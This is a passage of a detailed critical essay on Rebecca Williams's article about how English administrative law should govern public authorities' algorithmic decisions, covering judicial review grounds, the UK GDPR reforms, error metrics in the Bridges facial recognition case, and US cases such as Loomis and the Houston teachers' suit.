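# Rebecca Williams's "Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making"

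## The article and the law it starts from

Rebecca Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* is an article about how English public law should respond when public authorities use algorithms to make decisions about people. Williams is Professor of Public Law and Criminal Law at Pembroke College, Oxford. The *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies* published the article online in October 2021 and in print in 2022. She argues that courts can control these decisions with the legal grounds they already use to review officials, provided they make those grounds much more precise.

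The article opens with the 2020 grades for A-levels, the main exams that English pupils sit before university. The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to produce grades instead. After a public outcry, ministers replaced the algorithm's results with teachers' assessments. Campaigners had threatened to sue, but ministers dropped the algorithm before any court could rule on it. That summer the Home Office, also facing a legal challenge, dropped a tool for sorting visa applications before a court could rule on it.

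Williams aims to make good use of automated decision-making (ADM) possible while the law limits its risks. ADM covers any decision that an algorithm makes wholly or in part. She thinks public bodies are unlikely to give up algorithms, because money is short and software decides more cheaply than people do. A Guardian investigation in 2019 found that 140 of 408 UK councils were using them. She also thinks giving them up would be a loss, because human officials act on hunches and prejudices and treat like cases differently, and machine learning was already proving useful in medicine.

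The word "algorithm" covers even a decision tree on paper, such as the form English prisons have used to categorise prisoners. Williams distinguishes two kinds of computer system. A rules-based system follows if-then rules that people wrote. It may be complicated, but its programmers chose every rule and can show the rules to others. In machine learning, the software takes in data and builds its own statistical model of which inputs go with which outcomes. In deep learning, a type of machine learning, the data enter at an input layer and pass through hidden layers of interconnected nodes before a result comes out. Nobody wrote a rule that would explain the result, and publishing the code may not help much. People can still measure how well such a system performs, even when they can't follow how it works.

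### What judicial review checks

Judicial review is the procedure by which a court checks whether a public authority acted lawfully. Whether the authority decided well is not the judge's business. Williams uses the familiar comparison with a referee, who steps in when a player breaks a rule and not because the score is disappointing. The rules in question are the grounds of review:

- Jurisdiction. An authority has only the powers that the law gives it, often on a condition. If a statute lets a council house people who are homeless, the council must first interpret "homeless" correctly and establish that the applicant is.
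- Fair procedure. The decision maker must have no stake in the outcome, must hear the right people, and sometimes must give reasons.
- Relevant considerations. The authority must take into account everything the law makes relevant and nothing that it makes irrelevant. How much weight each relevant factor gets is usually for the authority to choose.
- Fettering and delegation. An authority may have a policy, but it must stay willing to listen to someone whose case doesn't fit. Nor may it freely pass on to others a power that Parliament gave to it.
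- Reasonableness. A court can strike down a decision that no sensible authority could have reached.
- Proportionality. This is a more structured test of the substance of a decision, which English courts apply chiefly where human rights or a statute call for it.

The proportionality test has three steps. The first, suitability, requires the measure to be capable of serving its aim, though a fairly weak connection is enough. The second, necessity, fails if a less intrusive measure would have worked as well. In the third, fair balance, the court weighs the measure's benefits against its harm to the people it affects. Suppose a council lets software refuse applications with no official involved. The council would have to explain why software that only advised an official would not have been enough to satisfy the necessity step. To meet the fair balance step, it would have to show that the savings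 justified the loss of transparency and any worse results for minorities.

Williams sees administrative law as helping government as well as constraining it. Officials can learn from case law in advance what they may do, and people are more willing to cooperate with an authority whose decisions they trust to be lawful.

### The statutory rules, then and now

When Williams wrote, legal challenges to public-sector algorithms relied mostly on statutes. In *Bridges*, the 2020 case on police facial recognition, the court had based its decision on the Human Rights Act 1998 and the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to have due regard to eliminating discrimination. The specific rules on automated decisions came from data protection law, mainly Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The UK has had its own version of this EU regulation, the UK GDPR, since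 January 2021.

Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right did not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consented, or legislation authorised the decision and laid down suitable safeguards. Granting a benefit or a visa seldom involves a contract. Consent is also of little use to public authorities, because Recital 43 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory preamble, warns against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance of power, and gives public authorities as its example. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, so Williams advised authorities to assume that a solely automated decision needed specific legislation behind it.

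Section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set out the safeguards for decisions made under such legislation. The authority had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it had taken a solely automated decision. The person then had a month to ask for reconsideration or for a fresh decision that was not solely automated, and the authority had a further month to consider the request, comply and report back. Similar rules covered the police and the intelligence services.

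Williams noted that Article 22 expressly gave a right to human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent, which hardly concern public authorities. She reasoned that the drafters must have expected legislation authorising automated decisions to contain the same protection, and the European data protection regulators took the same view in their guidance.

Much of this law has since been replaced or repealed. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Schedule 6 to the same Act repealed section 14. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, points out that the new rules are not retroactive, so a challenge to an older decision still has to use the old law.

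A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging that must consider how far profiling produced the result. The general ban now applies only to significant decisions that use special categories of personal data, such as health, ethnicity and political opinion. A solely automated decision of that kind needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. An authority also may not take any solely automated significant decision in reliance on Article 6(1)(ea), a new legal basis for processing data.

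Article 22C replaces the ban with safeguards. The organisation must give people information about significant automated decisions concerning them, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply whatever the legal basis of the decision, which closes the gap that Williams had to reason around. Unlike section 14, Article 22C sets no timetable. If both Houses of Parliament approve, ministers can make regulations that add requirements or specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

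The police have a parallel regime. They may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, as long as a person is meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision. The test for the intelligence services is looser, because their rules don't apply to a decision if a person merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it during the process.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, 2026). The ICO opened its consultation on the draft guidance on 31 March 2026.

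Williams's conclusion that an authority needs specific legislation before it can rely wholly on ADM was sound in 2021, but it no longer holds as a general rule. Decisions about a disability benefit, for example, will usually remain under the restriction because they involve health data. If anything, the common law now matters more, because an authority that no longer needs a tailored statute, with tailored safeguards, must still satisfy the grounds of judicial review.

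### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require an organisation that makes automated decisions about people to tell them so and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for them. The GDPR does not define "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation must provide this information when it collects data from the person, normally within a month if it got the data elsewhere, and again whenever the person asks.

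Williams thinks the common law can help interpret this phrase and others such as "suitable measures". She calls administrative law an ideal place to look for their meaning because it developed to control decision-making. The GDPR even uses the word "proportionate" in places, and public lawyers have a large body of case law on that term. She also predicts that courts interpreting "meaningful information" will very likely draw on the existing rules about giving reasons and about telling people the gist of the case against them. The two bodies of law would also meet through procedure, because someone unhappy with an automated decision goes first to the ICO, whose decision can be appealed to a tribunal and, rarely, challenged by judicial review.

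Scholars had been arguing over the phrase since 2017, and Williams reports three readings. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman took the GDPR to confer a right to a full explanation, which would have made opaque machine learning hard to use lawfully. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that people could demand only a general account, available in advance, of how the system works. They doubted that anyone could demand the reasons for a particular decision after it was made. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles proposed a functional reading, under which people must get at least enough information to use their rights under the GDPR and human rights law, and the amount needed will vary. Williams doesn't formally choose a reading, but the official guidance she cites, from the European regulators and from the ICO with the Alan Turing Institute, is consistent with Selbst and Powles's.

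The Court of Justice of the European Union has since given an authoritative answer for EU law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad credit risk. She asked how the company had arrived at that rating. The company cited trade secrets, and the little it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

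The judges began by comparing the word "meaningful" across language versions. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian uses one for "relevant", and the English can suggest that information is either intelligible or worth having. They held that these senses complement one another. They then read the phrase alongside the GDPR's general duty of transparency, and finally considered the phrase's purpose, which is to let people contest automated decisions. People cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons, so the judges held that there is a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person asking. Handing over a formula or describing every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. It could be enough to tell the woman how much different data about her would have changed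 the outcome.

This contradicts Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi on the main point. It supports Goodman and Flaxman more than one might expect. A company need not reveal its algorithm, but complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain, which is a problem for anyone whose model can't be explained plainly. Selbst and Powles's view is the closest to it. The Court of Justice's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, cited all three papers in his Opinion and referred to Selbst and Powles when he said that the phrase must be understood functionally.

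The judges did not, however, visibly draw on administrative law. They relied on the wording, context and purpose of the GDPR and on their own earlier data protection rulings, not on the duties of public bodies to give reasons or a hearing. Proportionality does appear in the passage on trade secrets, but the judges took it from a recital of the GDPR and from EU fundamental rights law. Under that passage, a company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case.

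So the case only weakly supports Williams's claim about where the meaning would come from, even though the result would be familiar to a public lawyer. It is not strong evidence against her either, because her prediction was mainly about English courts, and the firm that owed the explanation was private, which made public-law duties a less obvious model.

The ruling does not bind those courts, because section 6 of the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* provides that UK courts are not bound by decisions the EU court has made since the end of 2020, though they "may have regard" to them. The disputed phrase is still in the UK GDPR, since the 2025 reform altered only the cross-reference next to it. An English judge interpreting the phrase can therefore draw on both the European ruling, as persuasive authority, and the common law. The European argument from purpose should apply easily in UK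 law, because Article 22C also gives people a right to contest decisions.

The new cross-reference does affect another of Williams's points. She followed the European guidance in reading the information rights as applying whenever automated processing played some part in a decision. The UK text now ties those rights to decisions that require Article 22C safeguards, which are significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The words "at least in those cases" remain, which leaves a little room to argue for her wider reading. But if an official played a real part in a refusal alongside the software, the person refused may have to rely on the common law to find out why.

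## Measuring error and bias

An authority defending its software in court will want to say how often the software is right. Williams shows that there are several answers. She imagines a system that has learned to pick out pictures of suns and reject pictures of lightning bolts, and tests it on 14 suns and 9 bolts. It picks out 7 pictures (4 suns and 3 bolts) and rejects the other 16 (10 suns and 6 bolts).

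An error measure, or metric, is a ratio that counts these right and wrong answers in a particular way. She describes five:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Suns found, out of all the suns | 4/14 (29%) |
| Specificity | Bolts rejected, out of all the bolts | 6/9 (67%) |
| Precision | Suns, out of everything picked | 4/7 (57%) |
| Negative predictive value | Bolts, out of everything rejected | 6/16 (38%) |
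| Accuracy | Right answers, out of all the pictures | 10/23 (43%) |

A tester can work out precision by checking only the pictures that the system picked, but must also know what the rejected pictures really show to work out sensitivity or specificity.

Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the suns were cancers, ten missed patients would probably matter more than three healthy people sent for another scan, so sensitivity would be the better guide. If the system chose people for arrest, the three wrong picks might be worse. A system that picked all 23 pictures would score 100% on sensitivity and 61% on accuracy, beating the system in Williams's example on both, even though it would never reject a bolt.

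### Police facial recognition

The leading English case on these questions is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The force had put cameras on vans and poles at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Software called NeoFace Watch measured each passing face and compared it with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. It gave each comparison a similarity score and raised an alert if the score passed a threshold, which the user could change. A lower threshold catches more people on the list but also flags more people who aren't on it. After an alert, an officer compared the two pictures before police approached anyone. If there was no alert, the system deleted the face data immediately.

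Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said the cameras had caught him twice, once in a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He lost in the Divisional Court in 2019 but won on appeal, partly because the rules left too much unclear about where the police could use the cameras and who could go on a watchlist, and partly because the police had not met the public sector equality duty.

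On equality, the force relied on a review by one of its officers, Dominic Edgell, of about a year's deployments. Of the software's 290 alerts, 82 were right and 208 were wrong, a precision of 28%. For men, 64 of 188 alerts were right (34%), and for women, 18 of 102 were right (18%). Edgell noted that many of the false alerts for women involved two watchlist faces so generic that they matched a lot of people. He concluded that he had seen no bias.

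That is a generous reading of 34% against 18%, but the gap doesn't prove bias either, because precision depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. Software that treats men and women identically might spot 80% of the people on the list and wrongly flag one in a thousand of everyone else. If 10,000 men walk past and ten are on the list, it raises about 18 alerts and eight are right, or 44%. If 10,000 women walk past and five are on the list, it raises about 14 alerts and four are right, or 29%, because there are fewer women to find.

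Sensitivity and specificity for each group would have been much better evidence. For sensitivity, the police needed to know how many people on the watchlist had walked past unnoticed, which nobody knew. For specificity, they needed to know how many people who weren't on the list had passed without an alert. A rough estimate of overall specificity was possible, since the cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018. Even if Edgell's alerts came from only a tenth of those, the software ignored more than 99% of the people who weren't on the list. Nobody could break that figure down by sex or race, because the system had deleted the data.

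The figures on ethnicity were weaker still. White north European people accounted for 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, which leaves about five alerts for everyone else, about three of them false. Three false alerts would be a lot if 500 people from ethnic minorities had passed the cameras, but very few if 20,000 had.

The judges held that Edgell was dealing with the wrong set of statistics and wasn't an expert on the software. They accepted that the missing data were impossible to get, because deleting them was a privacy safeguard, but held that the software might still have a built-in bias that needed testing. There was no evidence that the software was biased, but in their view that didn't matter, because the duty is one of process. An authority must take reasonable steps to find out how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes, both before and after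 adopting it. Neither running a trial nor having an officer check each alert excused a failure to do so.

The rest of the equality argument was about training data, the faces the software had learned from. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that an unbalanced training set can produce more false alarms or more missed matches for some groups. The police didn't know what was in the set. Paul Roberts, who worked for the manufacturer's group, replied that it had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Jain answered that this wasn't enough to rule out bias.

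The judges declined to choose between them. The decisive fact was that the force had never sought to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias. The manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but it didn't allow the force to fulfil its own non-delegable duty.

Williams is only half right to think that the judges said they wouldn't adjudicate on the technical evidence and then did something very similar. They never decided whether NeoFace was biased, or whose account of the training data was better. But they did have to understand why statistics about alerts can't show what happened to people who didn't trigger one. Without that understanding, the ruling would have given the police little guidance.

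On one point Williams attributes more to the judges than they held. She quotes, as their conclusion, that confirming bias requires at least knowing the database statistics, such as the numbers of men and women and of different races. In the judgment, that sentence ends a summary of Jain's evidence and reads as his opinion. The distinction matters because a good independent test of the software's results might be enough if the sentence is only evidence, whereas a ruling would mean that an authority could hardly use software whose maker kept those statistics secret.

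More recent deployments have produced far fewer false alerts, but their data can still leave sensitivity unmeasured. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. Specificity was close to perfect, but these figures don't measure sensitivity, because a system that never raised an alert would also have led to no arrests and would have had no false matches.

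### When a model decides whether a power exists

In *Bridges*, a statute specified what the police had to look into. Williams expects further cases about jurisdiction, where a statute says that an authority may or must do Y if X is true, and the authority uses a model to determine whether X is true.

Williams starts with the 1993 House of Lords case *Regina v Monopolies and Mergers Commission, ex parte South Yorkshire Transport Ltd*. The Commission could investigate a takeover between bus companies only if it affected "a substantial part" of the country. Lord Mustill held that the court decides what such a phrase means. If the correct meaning is still so imprecise that rational people would apply it differently, the court will intervene only if the Commission's answer was irrational. The UK Supreme Court took the same approach in 2015, in a dispute over whether Eurotunnel had bought a ferry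 business or just some ships and other assets. The court treated the test as a question of law and gave the competition authority no extra deference for its expertise. The authority could decide how the test applied to the facts, unless its decision was irrational.

A court could treat a model the same way, by setting a reasonable range and letting the authority choose within it. But Williams points out that the court would then need to know what makes a model's finding reasonable. She asks whether it is enough for the system to be sensitive, or precise, or accurate, and doesn't answer.

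Which measure of error matters may depend partly on the statute. If an authority *may* take something away from people who meet a condition, the obvious worry is that it will use the power on people who don't meet it, which suggests measuring precision. If it *must* provide something, such as housing for homeless people, the worry is that it will turn away people who qualify, which suggests measuring sensitivity. A model could perform well enough for the first kind of provision and badly for the second.

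Where X has one right answer, though, no measure of the model's accuracy can justify a wrong decision. If the condition is that the applicant is under 18, and she is 17, a finding that she is too old can't be defended by showing that the model gets 99% of ages right. Williams's question matters most for conditions like "substantial", which leave room for judgment. Errors are hardest to count for these conditions, because somebody has to label the test cases first and reasonable people would label them differently. A model with a fixed cut-off also comes close to doing what Lord Mustill warned against, which is taking an imprecise word and "thrusting on it a spurious degree of precision".

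The *South Yorkshire* approach also leaves unclear who chooses the measure. The court chooses it if the choice is part of interpreting the statute, but if the choice is part of applying the statute, the authority makes it and the court will rarely interfere.

### Why software might get a closer look

Williams expects courts to defer less to authorities that automate, and she calls this loss of deference "a necessary price to pay". An official deciding whether someone meets a condition may never spell out the criteria, even privately, but someone has to write them down to build a rules-based system. Machine learning can leave a similar record, because in supervised learning people label the examples the software learns from, and a court can examine the labels. Automation thus turns choices that officials used to make implicitly, within a general area of discretion, into a series of explicit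 technical decisions.

Williams is surely right that judges will have more to look at, but it doesn't follow that they will apply a stricter standard. Courts leave some judgments to officials because Parliament gave those judgments to them, and that reason still applies when the official writes the criteria down. Mistakes should be easier to see when the choices are visible, so authorities would lose more cases under the existing standard.

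Williams has two other reasons for wariness, both concerning the duty to look for errors. One is that bias in software is measurable. Officials are supposed to be objective and fall short by accident, whereas a model trained on past decisions and the inequalities behind them learns to reproduce the bias. Williams argues that biased results are more predictable in software, though she doesn't claim that software will end up more biased than people. We can also measure those results and check whether a correction has worked, which is much harder with officials. She argues that being able to do this gives us a greater duty to do it. *Bridges* already supports something close to this for race and sex, since an authority that lacks the relevant information may have a duty to obtain it. Whether the common law imposes a similar duty for other groups is still open.

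The other reason is scale. A flawed system may make far more decisions than any one official, so more people suffer even if its error rate is lower. An official who gets 10% of 1,000 decisions wrong makes 100 mistakes, while software that gets 5% of 100,000 wrong makes 5,000. A fairer comparison is with the hundred officials needed to make the same 100,000 decisions, who would make 10,000 mistakes.

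The argument works better in two narrower forms. Software can make decisions that nobody would otherwise have made. NeoFace, for example, could scan 50 faces a second, and no police force would have had officers compare half a million passers-by with a list. Software also repeats its errors. A model will make the same mistake about everyone with the same characteristics, whereas someone misjudged by one official may do better with the next.

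### The certification proposal

After *Bridges*, a police force may want to check its software, but the supplier may refuse to release the data. Williams doubts that authorities can realistically insist on access in their contracts. They could accept a summary from the supplier, but they would have to trust it, and a detailed one might reveal what the supplier wants to protect. She therefore suggests that a regulator inspect the confidential data, much as a patent office does, and issue a "kitemark" to systems that pass. An authority that used a certified system "would then comply" with the equality duty.

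Williams proposes that a certificate should amount to compliance with the duty, but the Court of Appeal called the duty non-delegable. Yet the same judges criticised the force for having no independent verification, which would be odd if verification by someone else could never help. The sensible reading is that an authority can rely on another body's evidence but must know what the regulator tested and consider what the results mean for its own plans. The judges also repeated the settled rule that an authority must exercise the duty "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", and that ticking boxes is not enough. A certificate could therefore be very good evidence of compliance, but if it is to amount to compliance, Parliament would probably have to provide for that.

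One certificate also probably couldn't cover every use. Users can change the threshold, which changes the errors. Precision also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. For the imaginary software described earlier, with 80% sensitivity and one false alert per thousand people, 44% of alerts are correct when ten people in a crowd of 10,000 are on the watchlist, but only about 7% are when one person is. A regulator could certify sensitivity and specificity for particular groups at a particular threshold, but it couldn't promise a level of precision without knowing where the police would put the cameras. A check on the software also wouldn't cover the watchlist, which South Wales Police drew mainly from custody photographs, so a deployment could be unfair even if the software were fair.

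Certificates would also go out of date. Roberts told the court that the manufacturer typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, and the equality duty is a continuing one. Some faults appear only in use. In her 2024 slides *Accountable Algorithms and Criminal Justice*, Williams discusses the Post Office's Horizon computer system, which produced false shortfalls in branch accounts that the Post Office relied on to prosecute branch managers for theft. She cites a proposal by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose known bugs, audits and error reports. If those give grounds for doubt, that party should have to prove that the problems didn't affect the evidence. A similar rule would be useful for authorities that use certified software.

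techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, a notice from the technology industry's trade body, describes a plan similar to her proposal for the police, with a single regulator that could set standards, investigate misuse and enforce compliance. Algorithms that the Home Office funds must already undergo independent tests for bias. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences in performance by age, gender or ethnicity "at current police settings", so a force that changed the settings could no longer rely on the result. But the tests suggest a way round the problem in *Bridges*, because a laboratory can measure errors on faces whose age, sex and ethnicity it knows, and the police can go on deleting everyone else's data.

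In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of current and future technologies. Williams's kitemark was for public authorities generally, including those that decide on benefits or visas.

### Choosing a measure

In her 2024 slides, Williams returns to the question the article left open. She notes that systems can fail, but they can also "succeed differently", depending on the measure. The draft EU AI Act required "an appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying which kind. She quotes the criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues, who argue that computer scientists can explain the trade-offs between kinds of accuracy and fairness, but that these trade-offs should be made through legal and political processes. Williams thinks public law already has the tools, and that lawyers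 need to develop them into a "theory of metric choice".

Williams begins with Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Lord Hoffmann answered that the numbers matter, because a system that freed a thousand guilty people to avoid convicting one innocent person might not protect the public. Both are in effect judging how many wrongful acquittals to accept in order to prevent one wrongful conviction.

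Suppose that, in the suns and bolts example, a wrongly picked bolt is ten times as bad as a missed sun. Williams's system then scores 40 penalty points, 30 for the three bolts and 10 for the ten suns, while a system that picked nothing would score only 14. If the weights are reversed, as they might be for cancer, her system scores 103 and one that picked everything scores 9. Her system is not worth running under either weighting, and nobody could tell this from its accuracy alone.

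The theory uses the proportionality test. Under suitability, the statistical measure has to fit the system's aim. Williams suggests sensitivity and negative predictive value for detecting threats, and specificity and negative predictive value for preliminary screening. Her slide describes specificity as the share of rejected samples that were correctly rejected, but that share is the negative predictive value, which is 6/16 in her example, not 6/9. Judges and barristers are likely to confuse these measures too.

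Fair balance then requires the court to weigh the harm from the system's errors against the benefit of its correct results. Williams points out that a system could achieve perfect sensitivity by picking everyone.

Williams connects necessity to what she calls ground truth, the fact being predicted. Where the authority can check that fact, she would have the law require it to do so. A court could then ask whether the authority needed to act before checking. In one of her examples, a system flags people for help from social services because it predicts they will end up back in court, and the help starts only if they do.

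That is the most usable part of the outline, because a judge can apply it without choosing between measures. Most measures will pass the suitability test, so most cases will depend on fair balance, which gives no rule for weighing one measure against another. A judge who supplied that rule would be making the trade-off that Berk and colleagues leave to legal and political processes, and it is not obvious that a courtroom is the right place for it. A court could more comfortably require the authority to say which measure it chose and why, and then check whether the reasons make sense. Williams describes these tests as common law concepts that courts can use without new legislation, but proportionality isn't available in every case. In an ordinary benefits case, the claimant might have to show that the choice of measure was unreasonable, which is harder.

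Williams accepts that some cases will be more complicated, because there is no ground truth to check or because the authority must also treat different groups equally. Her example is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica objected that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, which is a difference in specificity. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that its precision was similar for both groups, meaning that a high score was about equally likely to be right for either. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect system generally can't equalise precision and both error rates, so somebody has to decide which inequality to accept.

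## Reasons, relevant factors and human judgment

### Choosing a system and explaining it

Williams expects people to challenge an authority's choice of system as well as its decisions. Courts have sometimes ruled that a whole procedure was wrong for a type of decision, for example because the tribunal wasn't independent. She infers that judges will have to decide whether an authority should have automated at all, how far, and whether it should have chosen a more understandable model. The Supreme Court has limited challenges to whole systems. Williams also sees a problem in how courts judge fairness, because they have tended to think a procedure fairer the more it resembles a court's. Software would always fail that test, so judges would need a better way of matching systems to decisions.

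Her more specific argument is about the gist, meaning the substance of the case against a person. Fairness may require an authority to disclose the gist even when it withholds the evidence. She relies on *R (Bourgass) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), a Supreme Court case about two prisoners kept in prolonged segregation. Staff had told Kamel Bourgass such things as "you are known as a threat to other prisoners". Lord Reed held that this did not explain why they thought so. Staff must normally give a prisoner "genuine and meaningful disclosure" of their reasons, in enough detail for him to answer them.

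Williams concludes that where the law requires an authority to give someone the gist of the case against them, as it may when their liberty is at stake, the authority very probably couldn't use a system that was too opaque to provide it. The comparison with Bourgass is a good one, because a bare score of "high risk" gives a person no more to answer than he had.

Still, the case doesn't fully support her argument. The prisoners had already won on another ground, so the remarks on fairness weren't necessary to the result. Lord Reed also accepted that a gist is enough where more detail would endanger an informant, prison security or some other overriding interest. And the prison staff knew their reasons, because they later set them out in witness statements. If a model is opaque, perhaps nobody could write such a statement. A court might then forbid the model, as Williams expects, or decide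 that the authority had done enough by disclosing the data it used.

Williams also alters Lord Reed's words slightly. He referred to the reasons "why authorisation is sought", which a prisoner needs before the decision, but she substitutes the reasons why "the decision was made". If his version applied to software, the authority would have to show people the score and its basis before anyone acted on it, which is impossible when a system decides instantly.

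Her supporting case is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), from the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores grew compared with the state average. It aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. A software company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept its method secret even from the district. Teachers couldn't check their scores, and an expert with much better access couldn't reproduce them. The district told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score.

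The magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers couldn't run their own tests because their urine samples no longer existed, and an appeal court had found the dismissals unfair. Smith thought that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the proper remedy for a policy based on secret algorithms was to overturn it.

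Smith was only deciding whether the claim could go to trial, so this wasn't a final ruling. The parties then settled. According to the American Federation of Teachers' press release *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers who couldn't independently test or challenge them. Williams writes that the district stopped using the scores when the case settled, but the district had already told the court that it had ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

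There is a bigger gap between the case and her argument. The teachers wanted to check whether SAS had used the right data and calculated their scores correctly. Smith treated whether the scores measured good teaching as a separate question. An independent expert could rerun a neural network on the same data and confirm its output without being able to explain how the network reached it. The case therefore helps people more when a system is secret than when nobody understands it.

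In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin went the other way. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the manufacturer wouldn't disclose how it weighed the factors. The court replied that he had seen the scores and could check the 21 listed questions and answers about his record.

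In a footnote, Williams accepts that the transparency argument was "less successful" in *Loomis*, but writes that the court didn't need to decide it because it "was in any event finding for the claimant on other grounds". This is a mistake. The justices upheld, without dissent, the order refusing Loomis a new sentencing hearing. He would have won if his transparency argument had been right, so they had to reject it to reach their result.

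Williams therefore can't set *Loomis* aside as she does. The case is awkward for her because her own example of a decision that requires the gist concerns liberty, and Loomis went to prison, whereas the Houston teachers stood to lose their jobs.

Williams could still distinguish the Wisconsin case. Neither American case binds an English court, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin found that the trial judge had given the scores little or no weight. It also required future reports to warn judges that the manufacturer had kept the weighting secret. Houston's district likewise argued that its scores were only one factor, but Smith thought it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would freely disregard them. Together, the cases suggest that people have a stronger claim to an explanation the more a score influences the decision. This principle is narrower than Williams's argument, and a court applying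 it has to find out how much the official relied on the machine.

### Correlation and relevance

The classic example of an irrelevant consideration is a teacher's red hair, which can't justify dismissing her. Williams thinks the law is unclear even about a factor as familiar as money. In 1997 the House of Lords let a council consider its budget when assessing a disabled man's needs, but a year later it stopped another council from considering its budget when arranging home tuition for a sick girl.

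Machine learning makes this harder, because the software uses whatever correlates with the outcome. Williams takes an example from marketing, in which a company used polling data to list the favourite brands of Leave and Remain voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum. HP Sauce came top for Leave. Even if a public decision could properly depend on how someone had voted, which is improbable, lawyers would probably say that the software couldn't use sauce purchases to decide, because they expect a relevant factor to have some causal connection with the outcome. Yet the software might be right more often than an official. Williams doesn't settle whether it could use such a factor, but she thinks the law of relevance will have to become much more sophisticated to answer that question.

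The premise about causes is doubtful. An official who sees a pile of unpaid bills may infer that someone is short of money, although the bills are evidence of the shortage and didn't cause it. In Williams's example, the vote is the relevant factor and the sauce is evidence of the vote. But the sauce is poor evidence about any particular shopper, and a person refused because of it would have no idea what to dispute. A court could object on either ground without a theory of causation.

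In the Wisconsin case, the state's corrections department had warned that an offender who was young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failure under supervision, would score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The justices held that this made the scores more accurate, because men reoffend more often and a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both sexes. Williams worries about this kind of reasoning, in which accuracy alone justifies using a factor. But Loomis hadn't brought a discrimination claim, and someone who brought one under English equality law might do better.

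*Tesco* (1995) is the leading case on an authority's freedom to weigh relevant factors. Tesco wanted to build a superstore in Witney and offered to pay for a new road. The minister considered the offer but gave it very little weight, and the House of Lords held that he was entitled to do so. Judges decide whether a factor is legally relevant, but they interfere with the weight an authority gives it only if the result is irrational.

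Williams suggests relaxing this rule when a system has a particularly bad effect on some group, even one that the public sector equality duty doesn't protect. She says the duty already limits an authority's freedom to decide how much weight to give each factor. *Bridges* suggests otherwise, because one of the principles the Court of Appeal listed there is that an authority makes that decision itself once it has considered equality rigorously. Courts could require authorities to consider the effect on other groups in the same way without changing the rule in *Tesco*.

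Williams's remarks about who designs these systems give a better reason for relaxing it. *Tesco* protects a judgment that Parliament gave to the authority. In Houston and Wisconsin, private companies had built the scoring systems and kept the details secret, so the public bodies couldn't have judged the weights themselves. She argues that authorities must make the real policy choices, if necessary by investigating a system before they buy it or by helping to design it. If an authority hasn't done so, a court has little reason to defer to it.

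### Officials who follow the machine

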